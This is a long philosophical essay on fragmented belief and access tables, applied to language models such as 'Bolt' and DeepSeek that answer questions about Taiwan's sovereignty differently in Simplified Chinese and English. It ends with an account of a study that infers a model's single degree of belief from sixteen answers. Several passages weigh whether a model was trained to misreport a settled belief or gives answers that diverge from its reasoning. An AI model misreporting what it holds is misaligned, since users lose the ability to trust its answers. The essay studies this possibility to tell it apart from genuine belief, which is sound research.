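Allowing the single set to contain contradictions doesn't help either. No action would get Lewis to the station in a town with an impossible layout, so believing in such a town could not explain the route he took. He acted sensibly in two ways that did not fit together, whereas someone who believed in such a town would choose directions at random or give up. Egan concludes that the problem is using one set for everything, whether or not the set is consistent. The philosopher Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Egan, following Seth Yalcin, prefers an atlas, with different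 maps for different occasions.

Egan compares what Lewis is disposed to do at one time. This avoids the reply, open to a defender of a single set of beliefs, that Lewis changed his mind on the way to the train. Even while standing on Nassau Street, Lewis is disposed to point along the tracks if he is on the train. The point is stronger for Bolt, because its weights stay the same, so it has both dispositions throughout, and changing the script gives it no new evidence about Taiwan.

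The defender's remaining option is to say that beliefs guided only part of the behaviour, so that Lewis's pointing on the street might express what he believes about Princeton while his pointing on the train is a habit. But both are deliberate answers to the same question, and it is hard to see why only one should count as expressing a belief. Egan describes a friend whose television went dark in a power cut, and who decided to check his email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on his computer. His embarrassment showed that he knew computers need electricity, but his plan made sense only if he expected the computer to work.

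This reply is more plausible for language models than for Lewis, because some of their answers look like recitation. R1 gave its standard replies without its usual reasoning, and Bolt agreed less strongly in Simplified characters when the claim used Taiwan's official name. But Bolt also leaned towards PRC jurisdiction in that script, which is harder to explain as a memorized slogan, and discounting the state position as recitation requires explaining this answer too.

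### Belief or going along with it

Fragments may also be too easy to attribute. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby considers a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street are like Lewis's. A defender of fragments might propose the law that someone who believes a claim will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But Norby argues that the only sign that a fragment is active is that it guides what the person does, so the law amounts to saying that people act on a belief when they act on it. Psychologists could make the law informative by discovering the conditions that bring each belief into use, but Norby thinks those discoveries would explain what people do without fragments.

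A weaker law would be that someone who believes a claim acts on it in some situations. Norby objects that people also do this with claims they accept without believing. Suppose someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." The listener knows the tooth isn't gold, but for a few minutes he talks as if it were, to keep the conversation moving.

Bolt might be doing something similar when it gives the state position to a user writing in Simplified characters. We could test this by changing the purpose of the conversation while keeping the Simplified characters. The listener would stop going along with the gold tooth if the police asked him to describe the thief. If Bolt still treated Taiwan as PRC territory when it listed tax authorities or checked a legal document in Simplified Chinese, it would be less likely that Bolt was just going along with the user.

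### Fragments as a theory of memory

Lewis and Egan describe how to attribute beliefs, and they leave open how the mind stores them. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) turns fragmentation into a psychological theory, in which the mind keeps information in separate stores and looks for contradictions only within a store. The mind normally updates one store at a time, and several stores may hold copies of the same belief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum contrast this with a single web of belief, in which a person consults all her beliefs at once and any change spreads until everything is consistent again.

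Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the mind sorts these stores first by where it learned their contents. A person who learns a new word in a café will recall it more easily when something reminds her of the café. This partly answers Norby's objection, because it gives conditions that experimenters can test. The pair's best-known evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, the bell rings repeatedly without food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the dog salivates again. They explain this by saying that the training in the second room changed only one of two copies of what the dog had learned.

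Egan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If every new piece of evidence changed every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike until the division disappeared, so something has to keep the evidence from changing some of them. A language model could meet this condition if training on Simplified Chinese text changed its answers in Simplified Chinese more than its answers in Traditional Chinese.

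Other evidence comes from an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, in which participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that a storeroom held oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next withdrew the claim. Ten minutes later, 90% of those who had seen the correction still mentioned these materials when they answered questions about the fire. When asked why the fire had spread so quickly, one replied that oil fires are hard to put out. Yet more than 90% of this group also remembered the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that they believed both the report and its withdrawal, and that questions about causes led them to use the withdrawn report. They may instead have mentioned the materials because they needed a cause and had no other to offer.

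In a Swedish study of choice blindness, people agreed or disagreed with moral statements, and the researchers then secretly reversed some of the wording, for example from "permissible" to "forbidden". Many participants did not notice and defended the opposite of what they had said. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these people held both attitudes, each controlled by different cues. But the participants might have had no settled attitude and simply defended whatever was on the page. This is also the main rival explanation of a language model's contrary answers. The Swedish researchers resisted the idea that participants had no settled attitude, because it would mean that half the population has no view on prominent moral issues. There is less reason to resist it for language models, since we need not assume that a model has a view on Taiwan.

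Bendaña and Mandelbaum do not claim to have refuted the single web. They suspect that the truth lies somewhere between the two theories.

### When the fragments meet

Lewis wrote that once the division healed, "straightway my beliefs changed". He came to think that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest. That direction is 45 degrees from both east-west and north-south, so he gave up his earlier claims about which way each one ran. He kept the claim that they were parallel, which had been in both fragments. Combining two fragments can therefore produce a belief that neither contained.

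Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose a similar principle, which they call speculative. When two fragments with contradictory information become active together, they merge, and the mind either deletes the weaker belief or moves it to another fragment. If the belief is only moved, a contradiction that seems to have gone could return later in a different situation.

Merging fragments is not always an improvement. According to Egan's chapter, his earlier paper *Seeing and believing* argued that a believer who forms beliefs unreliably may do better to stay fragmented, because this keeps bad beliefs from spreading. If a model had learned one fragment from censored text and merging removed the more accurate one, the model's answers would get worse in every language.

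In *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025), Sommer and Lombrozo tested what people do when they see their own contradictions. They wanted people who held inconsistent beliefs about familiar facts at the same time, with no chance to learn anything between answers. They preregistered both experiments.

In the first experiment, each of 500 American adults answered one of four sets of three multiple-choice questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. Half of the conditions used this order, which Sommer and Lombrozo call opaque because people answer the first question before anything reminds them of the relevant facts. The other half reversed the order, putting the general rule first. Participants could also answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set with that answer as inconsistent.

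In the opaque order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order. The researchers then showed each person all three questions and answers together and asked whether they wanted to change any answers. Only 83 people did, but about 70% of them chose a change that could reduce a contradiction. Those who had contradicted themselves were much more likely to change an answer. The researchers recorded which answers people wanted to change but didn't require new ones, so the experiment cannot show whether people kept one of their old beliefs or replaced them with a new one, as in Lewis's case.

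Participants might also have contradicted themselves because they read a question in two ways. To check this, Sommer and Lombrozo gave 274 new participants one set of the earlier kind and one set containing an ambiguous question. One ambiguous set asked whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks do, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who answers yes, no and yes probably took the first question to be about species of duck. All the questions were in the opaque order.

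| | Sets on general knowledge | Sets built on ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their reading of a question | 56% | 87% |

The contrast suggests that some of the contradictions on general knowledge were real. But even on that topic, more than half of the people who contradicted themselves attributed this to how they had read a question, though some may have said so to save face. By the strictest count, 8% of participants, or about 22 people, gave inconsistent answers, wanted to change them and blamed the answers rather than their reading of the questions. Sommer and Lombrozo consider this a highly conservative estimate. The experiments covered few topics and drew their samples from an online panel. Participants may also have formed some beliefs on the spot, such as whether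 whales have hair, so the experiments do not show that people had held contradictory beliefs for long, as Lewis had.

Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragmentation explains their results. If fragments correspond to topics, all three whale questions should fall into the same fragment. If each statement has its own fragment, fragments explain nothing. They think that inconsistency is normal, because no one can check every belief against every other, and that people correct only the beliefs they have in mind together. Their argument is a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum's separate stores, but less of a problem for Lewis, who said only that something about how beliefs are stored or used keeps them from appearing all at once.

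People do not always give up a contradiction when they see it. *Inconsistent yet unyielding* (2025) reports five preregistered studies and a set of interviews, with 1,635 Serbian participants in all, on the tendency to endorse inconsistent beliefs, known as doublethink. None of the three methods tested for reducing it worked, including one that made participants compare their own inconsistent beliefs. In the interviews, people did not see the inconsistencies as a fault. They blamed the format of the questions, weakened the claims they had agreed to or, most often, added conditions under which both claims could hold. Doublethink is a general tendency, so some participants may still have changed their minds about particular claims. But people may be more likely to change their minds as Lewis did about facts such as the direction of a street than about views they have reasons to defend.

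### Showing a model both of its answers

Lewis's account suggests an experiment on a model like Bolt. A researcher could put its answers in Simplified and Traditional characters into one conversation, point out that they conflict, and ask again whether Taiwan belongs to the PRC. If each answer expresses a fragment and both fragments are now active, Bolt should no longer assert both claims. It might keep one or settle on a third, such as that Taiwan's legal status is undetermined. The change should also affect related claims, such as whether Taiwan is under PRC jurisdiction, and hold in both scripts for the rest of the conversation. The split should return in a new conversation, because the weights have not changed.

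Showing a model an answer may not activate the fragment behind it. Lewis could have read a note saying that the railroad ran north-south and dismissed it as someone else's mistake. A better version would first have Bolt answer several questions in each script within the same conversation, so that it uses both claims itself, and then point out the conflict.

The other explanations predict different results, though they overlap:

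- If Bolt has no stable belief, its final answer should depend on the script of the last question or on which answer it saw last. The researcher could vary both.
- If training has taught it to misreport, it may return to the state position whatever the order. Merged fragments could also produce that result, so a consistent state position would not distinguish between them.
- If the words mean different things in the two scripts, it should be able to explain the two meanings and keep both answers.

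Keeping both answers would not rule out fragmented belief either. Bolt might reply that Taiwan belongs to the PRC under Beijing's law and governs itself in practice, adding the same kind of condition as the Serbian interviewees.

A change of answer would also show little without a control, because a model may adopt whatever its context tells it, as Ko's test with a system prompt showed. The researcher should therefore also show Bolt an invented answer, attributed to Bolt, on a subject where its real answers agree across scripts. If Bolt changed its answer there just as readily, its change on Taiwan would be evidence of compliance rather than of two conflicting beliefs being brought together.

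## Beliefs tied to the conditions of asking: Elga and Rayo's access tables

Lewis's fragments show how someone can believe contrary things, but a list of fragments leaves out when each one guides what the person does. Egan imagines a counterpart of Lewis who has the same two sets of beliefs about Princeton but uses them in swapped situations, so that on the train he uses the set that Lewis uses on Nassau Street, and vice versa. The two men have the same fragments but would give different directions. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, address this by listing a person's information next to the situations in which she can use it.

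### Jack and his neighbour

Elga and Rayo's example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately replies that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and insists that he knows it, but he can't recall it.

It is hard to say whether Jack believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden. If he does, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo compare his memory to a phone book. In the early 1980s, hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which sorted the same listings by number. Someone with only a number and an ordinary phone book would have to read through hundreds of pages to find the name.

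An access table for Jack records this difference:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible under that condition |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment number | The person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him an apartment number and asks for the name | No relevant information |

An access table pairs each elicitation condition, a situation in which someone has to answer or choose, with the information that person can use immediately in that situation. The information may be false, and the person need not have put it into words beforehand. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a customer may care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. Access tables are convenient for language models because a researcher can likewise fill one in without knowing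 whether the model stores a claim about Taiwan or works it out when asked.

One alternative to the access table is to say that Jack's beliefs are unstable, and that he comes to believe Beatrice lives in 23-H only when he hears her name. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack, before he was asked, made the answer come so easily. If it was a memory, a full description of Jack still has to include which memories he can recall under which conditions, and that amounts to an access table.

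The idea of unstable beliefs is more attractive for a language model, since no instance exists until a conversation starts. Perhaps the instance forms a belief about Taiwan when it reads the question. But the weights already existed, and they determine which belief a question in each language will produce, so a full description of them would still have to pair languages with beliefs.

### A table for a model with contrary answers

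Bolt is again the clearest measured case for a model's access table. On Ko's pair of statements about PRC jurisdiction and ownership, it scored −0.84 in Simplified characters and +0.81 in English. Each score is the probability of "yes" to Taiwan's statement minus the probability of "yes" to Beijing's. In Simplified characters, Bolt therefore said "yes" to Beijing's statement with a probability of at least 0.84 and to Taiwan's with a probability of at most 0.16. In English, it said "yes" to Taiwan's with a probability of at least 0.81 and to Beijing's with a probability of at most 0.19. Bolt thus accepted Beijing's statement and rejected Taiwan's in Simplified characters, and did the reverse in English.

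| Elicitation condition | Information accessible under that condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks in Simplified Chinese about PRC jurisdiction over Taiwan | Taiwan is under PRC jurisdiction | Ko's measurement of Bolt |
| A user asks the same in English | Taiwan is not under PRC jurisdiction | Ko's measurement of Bolt |
| A user asks in Simplified Chinese who collects taxes in Taipei | The PRC government does | Illustration |
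| A user asks the same in English | Taiwan's own government does | Illustration |

Only the answers in the first two rows come from a measurement. To enter them as information, we have to assume that Bolt's answers express information it has, and that assumption is a serious problem.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) extends the theory to degrees of belief. Each row of the table now contains a credence function, which assigns every claim a probability that represents how strongly the person believes it. Each function obeys the rules of probability, but functions in different rows may assign different probabilities to the same claim. The person should choose the option with the highest expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability), using the credences from the row for her present condition. If her beliefs are perfectly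 coherent, her table has a single row and this is the ordinary rule of decision theory.

Suppose an assistant has to choose between a domestic and an international form for a parcel from Shanghai to Taipei. Assume that the domestic form is right exactly if Taiwan belongs to the PRC, that the right form is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that the assistant's credence that Taiwan belongs to the PRC is 0.9 in Chinese and 0.05 in English. In Chinese, the domestic form has an expected utility of 0.9 and the international form 0.1, so the assistant chooses the domestic form. In English, the figures are 0.05 and 0.95, so it chooses the international form. If it instead had the average credence, 0.475, in both languages, it would narrowly choose the international form in both. Using the average would therefore mispredict its choice in Chinese and greatly understate its confidence in English.

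The 0.9 in this example is a made-up credence, and Ko's 0.84 is a bound on the probability of the word "yes". The two numbers are not interchangeable, because a model that has learned to recite a sentence can give "yes" a very high probability whatever its credence.

### Missing information and opposite information

Jack's two rows are consistent, so if someone reminds him of the name, he can add it to the row where it was missing without giving anything up. A model with the table above would have to give something up to fill in one row from the other, because its two rows contradict each other.

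Elga and Rayo also give examples of this kind. A witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police lineups, but when she works with a sketch artist, she just as confidently produces a fat, beardless face. Every competent cyclist typically starts a right turn by steering left, yet most say the opposite when they explain how to turn.

The witness is not uncertain, since an uncertain witness would hesitate and she never does. Saying that she believes both things is more accurate, but it leaves out which belief guides her in which situation. Elga and Rayo imagine another witness who picks beardless men out of lineups and produces sketches of bearded ones. He also "believes both", yet he would do the opposite of what she does in every situation. Models can differ in the same way. Bolt moves toward Beijing's position in Simplified Chinese, while DeepSeek Chat may move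 toward it in English, though Ko's ten questions are thin evidence for this. "Believes both claims about Taiwan" describes the two models equally well, but their access tables would differ.

A model that answers in English and refuses in Chinese, as several models in Pan and Xu's comparison sometimes did, looks more like Jack. Its Chinese row could read "no relevant information", but that would be a guess. Jack's groaning shows that he is trying to answer and failing, whereas a model that refuses might have the information in Chinese and decline to use it.

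A table can also list separate conditions for different tasks within the same situation. Egan describes Ron, an expert chess player who gives his classmates terrible chess advice, sometimes while he is playing well himself. At those times he uses good information for his own moves and bad information for his advice. Something similar may happen within a single reply from DeepSeek's R1. Qiu and colleagues found that its reasoning sometimes mentioned topics that were missing from its final answer. A table for R1 might need separate rows for writing its reasoning and writing its answer.

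### How finely to cut the conditions

If an access table can have one row for R1's reasoning and another for its answer, nothing yet prevents it from having a row for every sentence anyone might type. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, raises the worry that some pairing of information with situations will always match what a subject does.

Suppose a model is asked ten yes-or-no questions whose answers all depend on whether Taiwan belongs to the PRC, each in Chinese and in English. Its 20 answers can form 2^20, or 1,048,576, patterns. A table with 20 rows, one for each question in each language, can fit every pattern, so its fit is not evidence about the model. A table with one row for each language, and a definite view on Taiwan in each row, fits only four. If the model's answers match one of those four, that is evidence that the table describes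 the model.

A table with few rows must also use conditions that we can describe without looking at the answers, such as the language of the question. Otherwise, someone who has already seen the answers could make one row for "questions that the model answers with the state position" and another for "questions that it answers otherwise", and this two-row table would fit every pattern.

Elga and Rayo want the conditions to be fine enough for the table to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough for it to describe those dispositions in a reasonably systematic way. The row for "questions answered otherwise" does not give a systematic description, and neither does a separate row for each sentence.

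For Bolt, the requirement to be systematic suggests merging some rows. Its average scores on sovereignty were almost the same in Traditional characters and in English, so on this evidence the natural division is between Simplified characters and everything else, not between Chinese and English. Equal averages could still hide differences on particular pairs. The requirement to account for as much as possible favors splitting the Simplified row, because Bolt's answers there do not all lean toward Beijing and a further division would fit them better. Elga and Rayo do not say how much extra fit would justify an extra row.

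Their reply to this depends on what a table is for, and they leave two options open. A realist holds that one table correctly represents the subject's mind and tries to find it. Someone who treats tables as models looks only for the one most useful for a given purpose. On the second option, a two-row table may be a good way to summarise Bolt's answers even if training has taught Bolt to misreport a single belief, so the table does not compete with that explanation. A defender of fragmented belief who wants to rule out misreporting needs the realist option or evidence beyond the table.

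### Do the rows explain anything?

Norby's charge that fragments are trivial applies to an access table that divides conditions badly. His argument from psychology also suggests that a good division is hard to find. Whether someone recalls a memory depends on how recently she last recalled it, how often she has rehearsed it and what cues are present. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the letters "Sal". The cues that help differ from one memory to the next, even within what psychologists regard as a single memory system.

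Norby imagines someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may bring her beliefs about octopuses to mind and leave her beliefs about spiders dormant, although both concern animals and may belong to the same system. If every memory has its own cues, the conditions for recall will not fit into a few rows of an access table.

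Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, accept that beliefs are fragmented but object to this way of describing it. They call the version held by Elga, Egan and Rayo "just a restatement, and not an explanation, of the data", though they attribute this partly to different methodological concerns. On their view, a belief is a relation to a mental representation, which the mind stores in much the same sense that a computer stores data. Contradictory beliefs survive in separate stores, as in Mandelbaum's work with Bendaña. Applying this view to Bolt would mean looking inside the model for two representations of Taiwan's status.

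Elga and Rayo reply that finding patterns is one way of explaining things, and that a table with few rows captures them. They also deny that rows have to match parts of the mind. Ordinary decision theory assigns people degrees of belief without any claim about how the brain encodes them, and access tables are neutral in the same way. In their example, two aliens in a cantina might have access to the same information under the same condition even though their minds work in completely different ways. The example suits language models, but because access tables are neutral about inner workings, they cannot settle a dispute about what goes on inside a model.

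Elga and Rayo's neutrality answers part of Norby's objection, because his psychological argument counts against identifying rows with memory systems, which they don't do. They still need the cues to produce some larger pattern, and whether the cues do so is an empirical question whose answer may differ between people and models. A question's script affects every token in it, so script is at least a plausible candidate for a cue with wide effects.

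Representations alone may not justify fragmentation either. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* argues that if beliefs are stored representations, the explanation is that the person can access one and not another, and dividing them into fragments adds nothing. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* raises a similar dilemma, that fragments may either explain little or be refuted by the evidence, but it defends a model of belief that includes them.

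In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz objects that even fragments simplify too much. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but fail with seven or eight. A weak chess player, for instance, knows each move by which his opponent could checkmate him and still doesn't see the checkmate coming. Schwarz thinks the general problem is retrieving information in the format a task requires. Bolt's answers also show some gradual variation. Even in Simplified characters, its agreement that Taiwan is part of the PRC weakened when Ko used Taiwan's official name. A row for Simplified characters can describe the script's average effect but would miss this variation.

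Egan's chapter adds another constraint, which may be the most useful one for models. There should be something the subject could do that would make it wrong to attribute the beliefs to it. A researcher could meet this constraint by fixing the rows in advance, filling them in from some of a model's answers and using them to predict the rest, since the predictions could fail. A table with a single row for Simplified characters, in which Bolt accepts Beijing's whole position, already fails.

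### Reading information off answers

A table that passes this test would still describe only what Bolt says. Elga and Rayo state that an access table represents a subject's information, and that it predicts behaviour only for agents who use their information to further their goals. We can fill in the witness's table from her choices because we assume that she wants the police to catch the man she saw. If she wanted to protect him, she might help to produce a sketch of someone else, and entering "fat, unbearded face" in her table would misrepresent her information.

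To fill in Bolt's table, we likewise have to assume that Bolt uses its information to answer the question asked. On that assumption, the row for Simplified characters contains the claim that Taiwan is under PRC jurisdiction. But a model that had the same information in every language, and had been trained to repeat the state position in Simplified Chinese, would give the same answers. Since we have to assume that the answers are sincere to put the claim in that row, the table can't be evidence that they are.

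In the later version of their theory, Elga and Rayo suggest that a fuller treatment might give each row a value function as well as a credence function, so that wants can also vary with the situation. Someone might care about health in the morning and only about taste when cake appears. Once values can vary, Bolt's contrary answers fit at least two tables. In one, a case of fragmented belief, its credence about Taiwan changes with the script and its goal is always to give a correct answer. In the other, which is close to trained misreporting, its credence stays the same and its goal changes to matching what people usually say in Simplified Chinese. Egan welcomed the idea of fragmented values but warned that it gives a theorist even more ways to fit the same behaviour.

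This problem also arises with people, since we always work out beliefs and desires together from what someone does. But with people, we usually have other reasons to think that they want to answer a question, and Jack's frustration is good evidence that he does. For language models, the strength of the assumption that the speaker is trying to answer varies. It is weakest for Chinese models on the subjects where they give state positions, because developers in China work under rules on what their services may say. It is somewhat stronger for Bolt, whose developer has no such obligation, though Bolt may still recite phrases from its training text without any goal of reporting the facts.

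Elga and Rayo's other examples suggest that researchers should look at what a subject does as well as what it says. One patient with brain damage could not report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but when asked to put the card through the slot, she turned it correctly at once. The information about the angle was available to her for inserting the card, but not for reporting the angle or matching it. Similarly, a cyclist's explanation of how she turns does not reliably describe the information she uses to steer.

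For a model, the equivalent would be a practical task in which nobody asks for its opinion, such as checking a legal document about Taiwan. This would broaden the evidence, but the reasoning would still be circular, because we would have to assume that the model was trying to get the task right, and training might have shaped its behaviour on such tasks too.

### Belief relative to a question

Yalcin, who compared belief to an atlas, ties beliefs to questions. In his model, a question divides the ways the world could be into groups, one for each possible answer. "Which apartment does Beatrice Ogden live in?" makes a group for each apartment, and "Who lives in 23-H?" makes one for each possible occupant. A person can have a belief relative to one question but not the other, which fits Jack's case well.

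Yalcin's model fits Bolt less well. "Does Taiwan belong to the PRC?" divides the possibilities into the same two groups whether a user asks it in Simplified characters, Traditional characters or English. If a person's beliefs contain one answer to each question, Bolt cannot have contrary beliefs relative to this question. On Yalcin's model, we would therefore ask whether Bolt takes the scripts to raise different questions, for instance about legal claims in one and actual control in the other. That plausibly explains the answers DW got from DeepSeek, which were about national territory in Chinese and self-government in English. It is less plausible for Bolt, because its answers about jurisdiction also reversed.

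A defender could make beliefs relative to wording as well, so that the same question written in two scripts counts as two questions. Elga and Rayo discuss a similar move, in which a belief attaches to a claim together with a way of presenting it, and conclude that it can serve the same purpose as an access table. The defender would also face the access table's problem of how finely to distinguish cases. Yalcin's model needs constraints even without this addition. Möller Kalpak has examined how far the model could accommodate delusions as beliefs, while trying to say when question-dependent beliefs are rational.

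Others make belief depend on context without dividing it into parts. Clarke (2018) argues in *Assertion, belief, and context* that whether someone believes a claim depends on which alternatives she is considering, so the same state of mind can be a belief in one context but not in another. If Traditional characters led Bolt to consider Taiwan's view as a possibility, this account would most naturally explain a loss of confidence. It is less suited to explaining a switch from one firm answer to the opposite. Clarke's argument also relies on principles that connect belief with sincere assertion, so we cannot use it to determine whether Bolt's assertions are sincere.

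### In-between belief

An access table does not by itself settle which beliefs the subject has. Elga and Rayo prefer a suggestion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that each belief goes with a cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of it. On their version, it is appropriate to say that someone believes a claim if her table predicts enough of that cluster. They find Lewis's rule tempting but reject it. Applied to a table, that rule would count Bolt as believing whatever it has access to in at least one row.

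Schwitzgebel uses the idea to argue that some people are in between believing and not believing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who oppose him, list several of his cases. One is a mother who says her son does not smoke marijuana, yet becomes suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes and is apt to tell her therapist that she worries about it. Another is a driver who has received an email about a closed bridge but takes the usual route there anyway, remembering the email only as he approaches. Schwitzgebel thinks a simple yes or no would misdescribe such people, because they have some of the relevant dispositions and lack others. In his view, it is enough to describe their dispositions.

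He could describe Bolt in the same way. It has many of the dispositions of someone who believes Beijing's claim when the text is in Simplified characters, and few of them otherwise. On his view, it would be a mistake to look for what Bolt really believes underneath. Some of the dispositions he counts are dispositions to feel, such as disappointment on opening a cabinet and finding rye instead of bourbon. If language models feel nothing, Bolt lacks some of the dispositions that go with any belief, including the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Taiwan would still differ from Canberra, because Bolt's dispositions to answer questions about Taiwan also conflict with one another.

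Schwitzgebel's approach leaves some disputes about Bolt in place. A model that misreports a settled belief would presumably behave differently from a fragmented one in some situations, for instance by relying on a claim contrary to its report in tasks that its training never covered, and its dispositions would include that difference. If the two models behaved the same way in every situation, he would have no reason to say that one was fragmented and the other was misreporting.

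Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there would be a further fact. In their view, it is worth saying that someone believes both a claim and its denial because this tells us what her mind has stored. They also think many puzzling cases look indeterminate only because the descriptions are too short. When an old man gradually loses a name, we can test whether he recognises it when he hears it. Recognising it would show that he still has it stored and has trouble retrieving it. Similarly, someone who believes there are eight planets should agree to that faster than to the claim that there are fewer than 127, if he has to infer the second claim. For Bolt, they would want to know whether the weights encode two opposed claims about Taiwan or only one claim and a habit of saying something else. A table of Bolt's answers could not distinguish the two cases if both produced the same answers.

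## Testing for a single belief behind sixteen answers

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder in effect tested an access table with a single row, the smallest possible. They asked a model sixteen questions about the same uncertain fact, inferred one degree of belief from some of the answers, and checked how well it predicted the rest. This degree of belief is latent, meaning that no single answer reveals it exactly.

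### Patients, werewolves and survey experiments

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case is the profile of an American patient from a national health survey, and the uncertain fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the game domain, each case is part of a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players talk and vote to expose the werewolves hidden among them. The model sees what one innocent player could see, and the fact is whether a certain other player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, each case describes two versions of a survey experiment, and the fact is whether the average answer was higher for version A than for version B.

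The sixteen questions about each case take several forms:

| Kind of question | Number | Kidney version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Verbal scale | 1 | Is it very unlikely, very likely or something in between? |
| Range | 1 | Which of five ranges contains the probability? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient have a screening test? |
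| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a sick patient is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy one |

The last three kinds match one another. A bet that wins r points with probability p and otherwise loses one point is worth taking when p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1). For a 4-point win, that threshold is 20%. Someone who thinks the probability is 25% should therefore take the 4-point bet, screen if the threshold is 20%, and screen if a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test, but decline the 2-point bet, which needs a probability above 33.3%.

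Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. They kept only cases where they could read all sixteen of a model's answers. This excluded 37% of Llama's Werewolf cases and none of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

### How one number predicts an answer

Let z be the model's degree of belief that the uncertain fact holds in a given case, from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no question j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

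logit(P_j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j greater than 0,

where P_j is the probability that the model answers "yes", and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). In words, the log-odds of a "yes" rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the belief. β_j sets how steeply they rise, and α_j sets how ready the model is to say yes to this question whatever it believes. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) equals −α_j/β_j.

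If β is 2 and α is 2.77 for the question of whether to screen a patient, the tipping point is a belief of 0.2. A belief of 0.5 makes "yes" 94% likely, and a belief of 0.1 makes it about 16% likely.

For the question that asks for a number, Smolin and Wilder assume that the reported probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ, so they average z and scatter less when φ is larger. This ties z to the scale of probabilities. For the verbal scale and the ranges, they use a version of the first formula with several cut-off points.

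The method also assumes that the sixteen answers are independent once z is fixed. If we already know the model's degree of belief, learning that it accepted a bet should not help us predict whether it will recommend screening.

Without limits on the formulas, a single number z could fit any sixteen yes-or-no answers, because its first sixteen binary digits could record them and formula j could read off digit j. This is Egan's worry about access tables. Requiring β_j to be positive rules out such formulas, because a stronger belief must then always make "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder take this condition from Yamin and colleagues' *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), along with the condition that the belief should contain all the relevant information behind the model's choices.

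For each model and domain, they used about 64% of the cases to estimate the constants, 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and the remaining 20% for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from the answers to the three probability questions alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

### How well it worked

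Two measures, concordance and R², show how well the predictions matched the model's answers. Concordance is how often the prediction ranked two cases in the right order, among pairs where the model's actual answers differed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and R² was between 60% and 90%. Scores broadly followed general ability, and weaker models scored much lower. The weaker models' likelihood of acting tended to rise with z, but only loosely, while the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed level of belief.

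Those predictions still relied on constants that Smolin and Wilder had fitted to earlier answers of the same kind. In a harder test, they used one α and one β for all the questions, along with the threshold that each prompt implied. They then fitted the formula to two of the three matched kinds of decision and predicted the third, did the same with domains, or held out both at once. The strongest models remained highly predictable, with concordance close to 1 and R² between about 0.6 and 0.8. An interpretationist wants a belief to predict kinds of behaviour that were not used to infer it, and these results come close to that.

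For the best models, the probability given in response to a direct request captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking such a model for a probability is therefore a good way to measure its belief, provided nothing gives it a reason to misreport. Weaker models often showed framing effects, such as requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief but do not convert them into actions on one consistent scale.

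They also tested whether giving each case two latent numbers instead of one would improve predictions. The reported probability still averages out to the first number, while the second can push each decision in either direction. They predicted each answer from the other fifteen in all 27 combinations of model and domain, and the version with two numbers did almost exactly as well as the version with one. If a model used one belief when it reported probabilities and another when it bet, the second number should have helped.

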